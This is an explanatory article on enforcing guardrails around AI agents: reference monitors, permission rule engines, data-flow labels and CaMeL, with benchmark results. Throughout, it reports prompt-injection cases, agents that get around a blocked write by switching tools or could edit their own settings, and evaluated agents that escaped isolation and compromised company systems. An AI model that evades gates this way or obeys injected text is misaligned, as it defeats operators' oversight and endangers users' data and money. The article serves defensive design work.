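# Guardrails for AI agents: what immutability can and cannot guarantee

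## What a guardrail for an AI agent is, and what immutability could mean

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as sending an email or running a command on a computer, and reading the results. A guardrail is any control outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that limits what those actions can do. Examples include permission rules, sandboxes (which confine a program to certain files and networks), and requirements that a person approve an action before it happens. Calling a guardrail immutable means that it cannot be changed, but this has a definite meaning only if we specify who cannot change it and for how long.

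### The loop, and where a control can sit

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function that takes a sequence of text fragments, returns probabilities for the next fragment, and has no side effects. The model can affect the world only through the harness, an ordinary program around it that turns its output into action. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model proposes an action, the harness runs the matching tool, and the result returns to the model as new text, until the task ends. A tool is any function the harness can run for the model, such as a mail client, a payment service or a shell that accepts arbitrary commands.

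Consider the assistant that Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses as an example. It acts for a user through tools that send email and transfer money, and it works under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It never transfers more to any one recipient in a day than a fixed cap allows.
- Once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

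A program can check the cap by keeping a running total for each recipient and day, and it can check revocation by looking up one stored fact. Whether an email contains personal data depends on its meaning, and Ray leaves that check to a judge, a model that estimates whether an action breaks a rule and can be wrong. The cap also requires a clock that the assistant cannot set. When Li and colleagues had a tool return a false time to three commercial coding agents, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. A payment limit that took its date from the agent could therefore reset early if the agent had read a false date.

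For example, a user asks the assistant to pay a plumber's invoice. The harness gives the model the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the invoice, and the model responds with text that names the transfer tool, a recipient and an amount. No money moves until the harness reads this text and calls the payment service. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) uses the term "execution boundary" for the line between the model's decision and the event, and treats it as the only place where enforcement is possible.

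Controls can also sit elsewhere, with weaker or narrower effects. The operator can put a rule in the instructions or keep material away from the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise removing anything the user may not see from search results before the model receives them. The bank can impose its own limit. A log can record the payment afterwards, but that helps only with later payments.

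The component at the execution boundary is the gate, which allows, blocks or rewrites a proposed action before it takes effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) divides the gate's work into a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. Suppose the cap is 500, the plumber has already received 400 today, and the model proposes a transfer of 150. The gate suspends the call, computes the state it would produce (a total of 550), finds that the policy forbids that state, discards it, and returns an explanation to the agent, which may then try something else. In symbols, for a current state *s* and a proposed call *t*, the gate computes *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ describes what each call does to the state, and allows *t* only if the policy accepts *s′*. The check has to come first because, as *Kairos* (2026) points out, an effect on an outside party becomes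 irreversible as soon as it goes out. A changed file can stay in a staging area until someone accepts it, but an email can't be recalled once it has been sent.

### Instructions, dispositions and enforced limits

An operator who wants the assistant to respect the cap can write the cap into its instructions, choose a model whose training inclines it to obey, or have a gate track the total. Instructions and training affect what the model is likely to propose, while the gate controls which proposals take effect.

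*AIRGuard* (2026) compared putting a policy in the agent's prompt with having a guard enforce the same policy at runtime. Attacks on the agent succeeded in 22% of cases without the policy, 17% with the policy in the prompt, and 4% with the guard. The guard also lowered the score for useful work from 86% to 75%, while the prompt did not lower it.

The prompt does so little because the model receives the rule and the untrusted material as one stream of text. Even a model that recognizes the deception may still act on it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that in 25 of 509 logged executions, the model stated that the claim behind an action was forged and carried out the action in the same response. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not act once they had spotted the forgery. How well such an instruction protects an operator therefore depends on the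 model.

A model's tendency to behave well can also be mistaken for a guardrail. Li and colleagues tested whether coding agents would contact an internal machine that they should not contact. One product's model never tried in five runs, although its harness would not have stopped a shell command from reaching the machine. Someone who watched only the model's behaviour could have concluded that a control was working.

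Soft controls are still worth having. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites a report in which the production harness and system prompt cut a model's measured propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But it notes that such controls only lower the rate of failure. If a set of agents takes a million actions a day, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about once a day.

An enforced limit supports a different kind of claim, one that doesn't depend on the model's intentions. David and colleagues prove that if every effect must pass through a gate before it happens, and the gate itself works correctly, then the effects that occur satisfy the policy whatever model is behind them, even one that an attacker has hijacked or that breaks the rules on purpose. They checked the core of the argument with the proof assistant Lean. The result follows because any effect that fails the gate's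 test is blocked. The guarantee depends on both conditions, and it covers only the kinds of effect that the gate's designers modelled, in this case network connections, file operations and program launches. It doesn't cover information that an agent hides in the wording of a permitted message.

### What an enforced limit must satisfy

The conditions on the gate appear in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would share. The feared adversary was a legitimate user who could write and run arbitrary programs on the machine, as an agent with a shell can. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The monitor has to meet three requirements, and the study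 gives a reason for each.

*It must be tamper-proof.* If the programs it governs can alter it, its verdicts mean nothing.

*It must always be invoked.* If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements.

*It must be small enough to analyze and test completely.* Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

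Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test exhaustively. Describing a whole agent harness as the guardrail raises the same problem.

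Li and colleagues assessed current agent defences against Anderson's three requirements. Rules in a prompt failed all three, because the model may ignore them, an attacker's text can override them, and their effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect. Training a model to keep instructions apart from data partly met the requirement that a defence be hard to bypass, but met neither of the others. Gates and sandboxes outside the model could be both impossible to bypass and tamper-proof, though most were only partly verifiable. Placing a gate outside the model is not enough by itself, because the gate controls only the routes that pass through it, and one has to measure how many do.

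In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave two of the relevant principles their standard names. One is *complete mediation*, which requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires skepticism about any system that saves time by remembering the results of earlier checks. For example, if a gate confirmed the user's authorisation at nine o'clock and stored the result, the assistant could go on sending email after the authorisation was revoked at noon.

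*Least privilege* requires every program to run with only the permissions its job needs. This limits the damage even when the gate approves an action it should have blocked. If the assistant's payment credential works only for existing suppliers, a mistaken approval can send money to the wrong supplier but not to anyone else.

They advise designers to write rules that list what is permitted and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which nobody notices in normal use. The specialists in Help Net Security's account say that refusing tool calls by default is the most critical pattern for securing agents.

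All of these arguments depend on the trusted computing base, which is every component whose failure would break the guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor in this base, but not the model. It treats the model as untrusted and as a possible attacker of the trusted parts, much as an operating system must withstand any request from a hostile program. For the payments assistant, the trusted base also includes the running totals, the clock, the approved list, the record of revocation and the judge that looks for personal data. That judge is a fallible model, so the trusted base for the personal-data rule does include a model.

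None of this determines what the rules should be. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) observes that a reference monitor takes its policy as given. If someone sets a cap ten times too high, the monitor will enforce that cap.

### Error, injection and evasion

The easiest case for a guardrail is an agent that makes a mistake, such as misreading an invoice and paying 5,000 instead of 500, or paying the same bill twice. Even a control with gaps catches a good share of these errors, because the agent isn't trying to get around it. The danger is in taking that record as evidence that the control would also stop deliberate attempts. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson noted that the systems of the time gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones.

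In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads. For example, an invoice might contain a hidden sentence telling an email assistant to forward the customer file to an outside address, and the model follows it as though it had come from the user. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that once a model holds credentials, an injection can disclose data or change records without authority. According to Help Net Security, the risk is greatest when an agent combines access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate outside. An email assistant has all three by design. The attacker can also study the defences and try repeatedly.

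The agent itself may also look for a way around a guardrail, even without malice. In one test by Li and colleagues, a coding agent completed a forbidden file write in all five runs, in four of them by switching to a different tool after the first rejected the write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a more serious incident at OpenAI, in which agents under internal evaluation, with some of their safeguards reduced, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

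The theorem of David and colleagues treats all of these alike, since it assumes nothing about the agent. Real gates do not fully meet the theorem's conditions, so the cause of a forbidden action matters a great deal. An error gets through a gap in the gate by chance, an injected agent gets through if the attacker knows of the gap, and an agent searching for a way through may find a gap that nobody knew about. Designers therefore need to state which case they built for. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, are unusually clear about this. They assume an agent that turns harmless documentation into commands. Their gate stopped a live agent in all 23 trials in which it attempted a forbidden action while following published instructions, but they warn against deploying the gate as though it could withstand an agent that writes commands to evade it.

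### Immutable in what part, against whom and for how long

Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent with a shell could edit the configuration that installs their gate, because the gate runs on the same machine as the agent. Each entry in the gate's log contains a digest of the previous entry and a signature under a key that the operator holds. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning any later edit can be detected, but it would not stop an agent from switching the gate off. A claim that "the guardrail is immutable" could refer to the wording of the rule, the program that applies it, the settings that put the program in the agent's path, or the log, and making one of these immutable does little to protect the others. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents they tested could write to their own settings files in the most permissive mode, but the researchers did not test whether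 the products would adopt the changes.

Some of the information a rule depends on must stay changeable for the rule to work. The rule about revocation can be permanent, but the record of whether the user has revoked access must change on the day it happens. The list of approved recipients must change when the user takes on a new accountant. If the assistant can add names to that list, it could approve any recipient and then email them personal data, even if the ban on emailing such data to unapproved recipients is immutable.

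To find out whether a user called O'Hara could read a file, Saltzer and Schroeder would check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change the list of those who have access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. We can find out whom a guardrail binds by running the same checks on the agent, then the operator, then everyone else.

The minimum is a rule that *the agent* cannot edit, because otherwise the other protections fail as soon as the agent looks for a way around them. The operator can achieve this by keeping the policy and the gate where the agent's credentials give it no access. The agent may still suggest a higher cap, as long as someone else decides. The operator can still change the rule to correct mistakes, so anyone who deceives the operator or steals the operator's password can weaken it.

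Customers whose records the assistant handles may reasonably want a stronger guarantee, that the company running the assistant cannot lift a ban on emailing personal data simply for convenience. Someone else, such as a vendor, a regulator or a second officer, must then hold the power to amend the ban. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. This arrangement slows corrections and gives the holder of the second key some influence over how the company operates.

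If *nobody* can edit a rule, nobody has to be trusted to change it, but it has to be right from the start. This is practical over short periods. For example, some operating systems let a program give up permissions that it cannot regain while it runs. It suits agents poorly over long periods because their tasks change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps, which do a fixed set of things under permissions chosen in advance. Users give agents new tasks in ordinary language, and the permissions that suit one task are wrong for the next. Mistakes in the rule, such as a cap with a misplaced zero, also couldn't be corrected. And whoever owns the machine can usually get around the rule by shutting the system down and starting another assistant without it.

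A claim of immutability should also state how long the limit lasts, which is easy to overlook because a running system doesn't show when its limits lapse. Li and colleagues found that resuming an earlier session restored its content but not its permission mode, so a limit fixed for one session did not necessarily hold in the next. For the payments assistant, a complete claim would read something like this: "Until the user revokes access, the assistant cannot change the cap, the program that applies it, or the totals and clock that the program reads. Two named officers acting together can change the cap, effective the following day."

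## Permission rules on tool calls and on the flow of data

Preventing an agent from changing a payment cap is useless if the gate can't identify the calls the cap applies to. Gates use permission rules to identify those calls. With the simplest rules, the gate checks one tool call at a time. This is practical because a tool call, unlike the text a model reasons in, has a fixed structure, with a tool name and a list of arguments such as a recipient and an amount.

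### One tool call through a rule engine

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent obeys and proposes a call to its email tool with the outside address as the recipient and the inbox as the body.

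At that point the policy contains four rules, and all four grant permission. The agent may search for Alice's email, look up the user's Slack details, read the 20 most recent messages, and post to Slack if the recipient is the user's own account. The engine deals with the proposed call in a fixed order:

1. It selects the rules that name the tool in the call.
2. It puts the rules that forbid ahead of the rules that allow.
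3. It takes each rule in turn, inserts the call's actual arguments into the rule's conditions, and works out whether they hold.
4. It stops at the first rule whose conditions hold. If that rule allows the call, the call goes ahead unchanged. If the rule forbids it, the engine carries out a fallback instead.
5. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

None of the four rules names the email tool, so the engine blocks the call at the last step. It sends the agent a message that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. The agent then posts the summary to Slack, which the fourth rule allows, so the user still gets the work done. A rule can also specify a different fallback, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The gate in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) has a separate verdict for doubtful calls, "pending", which suspends the agent for up to five minutes while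 a person decides.

When one rule allows a call and another forbids it, the prohibition takes precedence, a convention known as deny-overrides. Suppose the payments assistant may transfer up to 500 to any supplier, but another rule forbids transfers to one supplier under investigation. Both rules apply to a transfer of 100 to that supplier. The engine blocks it regardless of the order in which the operator wrote the rules, and adding another permission does not unblock it. Because the engine also blocks calls by default, a call goes through only if at least one rule allows it and no rule forbids it.

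The convention doesn't specify what happens when a rule produces an error. In Cedar, Amazon's language for authorization rules, the engine ignores such a rule, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). A broken permission therefore tends to cause a refusal, while a broken prohibition can let through a call it should have stopped. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), Cedar reduces this risk by checking rules before use against a schema, a list of the users, actions and attributes that exist in the application.

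Rules can also work as written and still give the wrong result, because they match the form of a call and not its purpose. Yuan and colleagues' gate searches each call's arguments for 22 patterns typical of attacks. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them ordinary database queries whose conditions resembled a known attack.

### What the rule languages can express

Cedar was designed for ordinary software, to decide whether a certain person may do a certain thing. A rule names a principal (who is acting), an action and a resource (what they are acting on), and can add conditions on their attributes. In an example from *Cedar* (2024), one rule lets users create task lists and another forbids interns from creating them, so an intern's request fails.

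Progent's rules apply to tools and their arguments, and their conditions can use comparisons, list membership and text patterns. Each rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require the user to confirm a financial transaction above a threshold. A rule can also make the agent examine its own action, but that leaves the decision to the model.

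*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a more expressive system whose rules are written in the database language Datalog. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as a graph in which each event points to the later events it may have influenced. A rule can therefore depend on everything that led up to a call. For example, one rule can define an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Because this definition refers to itself, it covers chains of any length. Another rule can then forbid sending out anything that is both tainted and derived from secret data.

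| Language | What a rule refers to | Possible outcomes | Use of earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Who acts, the action, its target, and their attributes | Allow or deny | None |
| Progent | The tool and its arguments | Allow, or block and then stop, ask the user or return a message | None within a rule, though the policy can change between steps |
| AgentSpec | A triggering event and a condition | Responses such as user confirmation or self-examination | Can't follow chains of influence |
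| FORGE | The call, the identity behind it, and the events that may have influenced it | Allow, or deny with an explanation | Follows chains of any length |

Like any gate, FORGE's must intercept every relevant action. Its broader reach also requires the graph to record every relevant influence. If a link is missing, the gate applies the rules to an incomplete history, while an unnecessary link only makes the gate stricter.

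All of these engines take their rules as given, so it matters who writes them. Progent has a language model write the rules for each task from the user's request, and a solver checks that later revisions don't add permissions without approval. Shi and colleagues tested these model-written rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses prompt injections to try to divert agents handling banking, chat, travel and office work. When GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the rules, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

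*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and got a much less encouraging result. Attacks got past the rules on 14 of the 15 models, in 676 of 13,935 attempts (4.9%), compared with 16.7% for undefended agents. The rules were also too strict in places, and the share of harmless tasks the agents completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Larger models did not write safer rules. In the Qwen3 family, the success rate of attacks on agents with Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models followed injected instructions more readily and their rules did not make up for it.

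### When simple checks raise task success

In most tests, a gate that blocks actions makes an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports an exception on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers by changing records in a database. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, so an agent can cancel a booking that the airline's policy protects, receive no error and tell the customer that everything is in order. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

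The researchers added four checks, each a short program that reads the proposed call and the current database before any change goes through. One refuses a cancellation unless the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken make the booking eligible. The others cover baggage allowances, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% in 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

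The explanation is that a wrong cancellation spoils the task for good, while a refused one leaves the agent a chance to do something else. Success on the 26 tasks where a check stepped in rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, whereas the small change on the other 24 could be chance. Checks of this kind therefore help under fairly specific conditions:

- The tools must carry out forbidden changes without complaint.
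- A program must be able to decide the rule from the call and the database.
- The tasks must lead the agent to break the rule.

The benchmark's retail tasks don't meet the first condition, because the shop's own tools already reject forbidden changes. With checks added, the success rate on these tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. That difference could be due to chance, and it came mostly from a bug in one of the checks.

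Almost all the benefit on the airline tasks came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Only 2 of the baggage check's 42 refusals were correct. A deterministic check repeats its mistakes consistently, so each check needs its own audit. The agent also may not recover after a refusal. On one task, it kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the airline's policy but tested them on the same tasks throughout, and did not try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt instead. The refusal messages include an explanation of what the agent did wrong, so some of the improvement may come from this advice rather than from the block. Their harness also lets a call through if a check crashes, which avoids needless refusals but would be a poor choice against an attacker.

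More capable models also benefit. The same four checks raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers ran that experiment only once. Palumbo and colleagues turned the benchmark's policies into Datalog rules and tested them with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success on the airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, though Gemini's score fell slightly. On the retail tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. Nearly all of the airline gain again came from cases in which the gate had blocked something. These made up 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, and success in them rose by 31 percentage points.

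### Why rules on single calls fail across steps

Every airline check could reach its verdict from one call and the state of the database. Rules about confidential data often can't, as Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, show with an example. Tether is a gate for agents that use a shell, and most of its developers work at Google DeepMind. In their example, a company's inventory file must not reach an outside site. The agent may read the inventory for local checks, and may upload a harmless status report to the code-hosting site GitHub. It proposes three commands:

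1. Upload the report.
2. Copy the inventory into the report file.
3. Upload the report.

The first and third commands are identical, but the first is harmless and the third would reveal the inventory. A rule based only on the command can't distinguish them, so a Cedar rule that permits uploading the report to GitHub permits both uploads. Forbidding the copy would also be wrong, since copying a file on the user's own machine does no harm.

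Letting rules refer to past calls is of limited help, because each sequence of copies needs its own pattern. Dogwood, Amazon's extension of Cedar, lets rules refer to a log of earlier events, by default over the last 24 hours. One rule can then block the upload of a file that the agent copied from the inventory. If the agent instead copies the inventory to a temporary file and copies that file into the report, the rule no longer applies. The operator needs another rule for two copies, another for three, and so on. With *m* ways of copying, a chain of *j* copies can take *m*^*j* forms, so three ways of copying and chains of up to four copies require 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns.

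The operator could instead forbid uploading any file that the agent wrote after reading the inventory. This rule covers chains of any length, but it also blocks a status report that the agent made from a public template and that contains nothing from the inventory. To tell these cases apart, the gate has to keep a record of each file.

### Labels and how they spread

Tether gives each file a security label. For confidentiality, the labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A separate scale marks data as Trusted or Untrusted. When data from two sources comes together, the result takes the more restrictive label on each scale. This operation is called a join, with the symbol ⊔:

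(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)

If the agent combines the company's inventory with a page from an unknown website, the gate treats the result as both confidential and unreliable.

The agent's context, meaning the text that the model has read so far, has a label too. The gate updates the labels after each action that it allows, according to what the action does:

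- *Reading a file* joins the file's label to the context's label, because the model now knows what the file contains.
- *Writing to a file* joins the context's label to the file's label, because the model may be writing down anything it has read.
- *Copying a file* gives the destination the source's label (joined with a label for the folder it is in). The context's label stays the same, because the data never passed through the model.

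In the example, the inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public. A single rule, which replaces the 120 patterns, allows uploads only of Public files. The first upload passes. Copying the inventory into the report is also allowed, but it makes the report Sensitive, so the second upload fails. If the agent had copied the data through five temporary files, each would have become Sensitive in turn, and the second upload would still have failed. A report copied from the public template would have stayed Public.

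It matters that copying doesn't count as reading, because once the context becomes Sensitive, so does everything the model writes, and the model can't unread a file. Such coarse tracking soon leaves an agent unable to do much. Palumbo and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent and a built-in defence that keeps repeating the user's request. On its own, this defence let 14.1% of attacks succeed, and the agent completed 83.7% of harmless tasks. A policy from an earlier system, FIDES, blocks every consequential action once the context contains untrusted material. It reduced successful attacks to 0.6%, but also reduced completed tasks to 33.2%.

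The researchers' own policy examines each action more closely, checking whether the user requested its effect and where its target came from. It let through 0.9% of attacks, about as few as the FIDES policy, and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. Much of the loss in completed tasks from controlling data flow thus depends on how finely the rules distinguish between flows. Even under the better policy, the agent failed about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

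### Running a command on trial

Labels are useful only if the gate can determine what each action does, which is hard for shell commands. A command that starts a script may open hundreds of files and contact several servers without naming any of them. Running the command would reveal its effects, but might also cause the damage the gate is meant to prevent.

Tether gets around this by running the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. The command can read the real files, but any change it makes goes into the layer. Tether records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or uses the network. It translates these into a short list of actions, such as "copy this file to that one", and checks each against the policy. If every action passes, Tether commits the changes to the real files. If any action fails,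 it discards the layer and leaves the labels unchanged.

The layer can't hold back network requests, so a local relay holds each one while the gate checks everything the command has done so far. The relay then forwards the request or drops it. If a later action in the same command breaks a rule, Tether can still discard the file changes, but it can't take back a request already forwarded.

System calls show which files a program opened but not what it did with the contents. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether therefore assumes that data flowed from the first to the second, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This can block harmless commands, but it makes Tether less likely to miss a real flow. The translation from system calls to actions is part of the trusted computing base, along with the operating system's kernel, the file layer and the relay. Sistla and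 colleagues prove properties of their policy with the proof assistant Lean, but the proofs take the translated actions as given. Their adversarial testing found gaps in the translation, such as a type of file link that it had missed. Three rounds of repairs reduced the test attacks' success rate from 40% to 0%.

### How well Tether works

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two benchmarks of agents doing software work, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Both contain records of agents that did only their assigned task and of agents that also pursued a harmful side task. They replayed these records step by step. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a second model reviews each command before it runs. For comparison, the researchers ran this mode with its default rules, and again with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

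| | Tether | Auto mode, default | Auto mode, given the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked (of 199) | 100% | 86.9% | 82.4% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest: harmless runs blocked (of 218) | 2.3% | 35.3% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena: attacks blocked (of 145) | 100% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| LinuxArena: harmless runs blocked (of 1,372) | 5.0% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Both: attacks blocked (of 344) | 100% | 91.6% | 89.2% |
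| Both: harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) | 4.7% | 9.7% | 3.5% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks, while both versions of auto mode missed some. The reviewing model missed attacks inside scripts, where the command doesn't show what the script does, and it applied the list of permitted sites inconsistently even when given it. However, Tether's lead comes mostly from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only 2 of 145 attacks and blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether did.

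Many of Tether's 74 refusals of harmless runs are defensible. In 50 cases the agent edited a protected system file that its task had not mentioned, and in 7 it contacted a site that the task had not declared. The other 17 show a weakness. A search across the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them all and blocks the agent's next actions.

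The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether can follow. The researchers left out runs that needed outside services they couldn't imitate or that they couldn't replay from start to finish. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, the tracing captured it, and Tether had a model of what it does. The score doesn't cover runs with background processes or database queries, or attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as writing malicious code into a file that the agent is supposed to edit.

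Sistla and colleagues also examined runs that they could replay but had left out of the main test. They report that 28.2% of these runs for MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% for LinuxArena require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. The percentages are shares of the excluded runs, not of the whole benchmarks or of the attacks alone. The paper doesn't say how many runs were excluded in this way, so one can't work out what proportion of all attacks would escape a gate like Tether. A stricter policy that refuses all background processes and database access could intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5% of these runs, respectively. It would block these actions whatever their purpose, so it would also stop legitimate database work.

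The false alarm rate could also be higher outside the benchmarks, because the researchers revised drafts of the shared rules on benchmark traces until the rules no longer blocked too much. They also set the permitted files and sites for each task from its description, which an operator would have to do as well. Even a 4.7% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 were attacks, a gate with Tether's measured rates would stop all 10 along with about 470 harmless runs.

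### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

Tether lets a model read untrusted text and then limits what the agent can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead splits the agent in two so that the model choosing its actions never reads the untrusted text.

In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find Bob's email address in the messages of a chat channel and send him a note about a meeting. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address, and sends the note to that address. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a quarantined model that reads the messages but has no tools and can only return a value.

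An injection in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the program is written before any model reads the messages. It can still corrupt the value, for example by getting the quarantined model to return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter therefore records where every value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against policies before each tool call. A policy can block messages to any address that comes from an untrusted source, but it would also block the legitimate version of this task, since Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

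CaMeL's security has remained strong in later tests, but its effect on agents' usefulness varies widely. Xu and colleagues ran it on their 15 open-weight models, and only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against a single model. With CaMeL, the agents completed 24.9% of harmless tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence, and used more than three times as much text per task. Much of this was because small models are poor at writing the programs. On one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of failures fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models grew.

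Xu and colleagues propose an alternative, CapLite, that doesn't use a program. Before the model reads any data, it lists the actions that will change anything. Ordinary code then checks that each recipient, amount or web address appears word for word in the user's request. None of the same 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, but the agents still completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks. The researchers attribute most of the loss to the small models' planning.

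CaMeL's guarantee also covers only a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and a messaging agent, and protected all three with CaMeL. The coordinator put a summary of the database's contents into its instructions to the messaging agent. CaMeL assumes that an agent's instructions come from a trusted user, so the messaging agent's planning model treated the summary, including an injection from the database, as part of those instructions. The messaging agent then sent private data to an outsider. Each agent followed its own rules, but none passed on the fact that the summary was untrusted.

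The remedy was to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that data keeps its record of origin. On a benchmark of such systems, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with separate channels. Separating the channels made the agents less useful, but the loss was smaller for more capable models and modest for the strongest. If that trend continues, the low completion rates that Xu and colleagues found will be due more to the limits of small models than to the design.

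Because CaMeL's plan is a program, a gate can also check it before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that responds to security alerts and needs the incident team's approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL's own policies check one call at a time, so a plan that omits the approval would fail only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long analysis. The researchers convert the plan into a diagram of all the paths it could take and use a standard verification tool to search for one that reaches the disconnection without approval. If the tool finds such a path, the planning model receives it and revises the plan. The diagram simplifies loops, so the tool sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, still can't be checked until the call.

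## Which policies a blocking gate can enforce

Whether a gate can enforce a policy depends largely on when a violation becomes definite. A gate can stop a transfer that would exceed a cap, but it can't guarantee that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, however expressive its rule language, because it has to decide on the payment before anyone knows how the run will end.

### Safety and liveness

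A trace is the sequence of actions that an agent carries out, and a prefix is any opening stretch of it. Suppose the payments assistant sends an email, the user revokes its access, and the assistant sends another email. The second email breaks the rule on revocation, so these three events form a bad prefix, a finite beginning that breaks the rule whatever comes next. A policy is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. The transfer cap is also a safety property, because a violation is definite once a transfer takes the total over the cap.

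A *liveness property* is one that can still be satisfied no matter what has happened so far. If a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, an assistant with fifty unconfirmed payments hasn't yet broken the rule, because the confirmations may still come.

Let *P* be the set of infinite traces that a policy permits, treating an agent that stops as one that does nothing forever. Let *x* and *y* be infinite traces, *u* a finite one, and *xₙ* the first *n* actions of *x*. Two traces written side by side, such as *uy*, mean the first followed by the second.

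- Safety: ∀*x* ∉ *P* ∃*n* ∀*y*: *xₙy* ∉ *P*
- Liveness: ∀*u* ∃*y*: *uy* ∈ *P*

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) credits Leslie Lamport with the first informal definitions of safety and liveness. It also cites a proof by Bowen Alpern and Schneider that every policy on single traces combines a safety property with a liveness property. One such policy is "Pay only approved suppliers, and eventually confirm each payment." A gate can enforce only the first half, which is the safety property.

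### Monitors that stop a program

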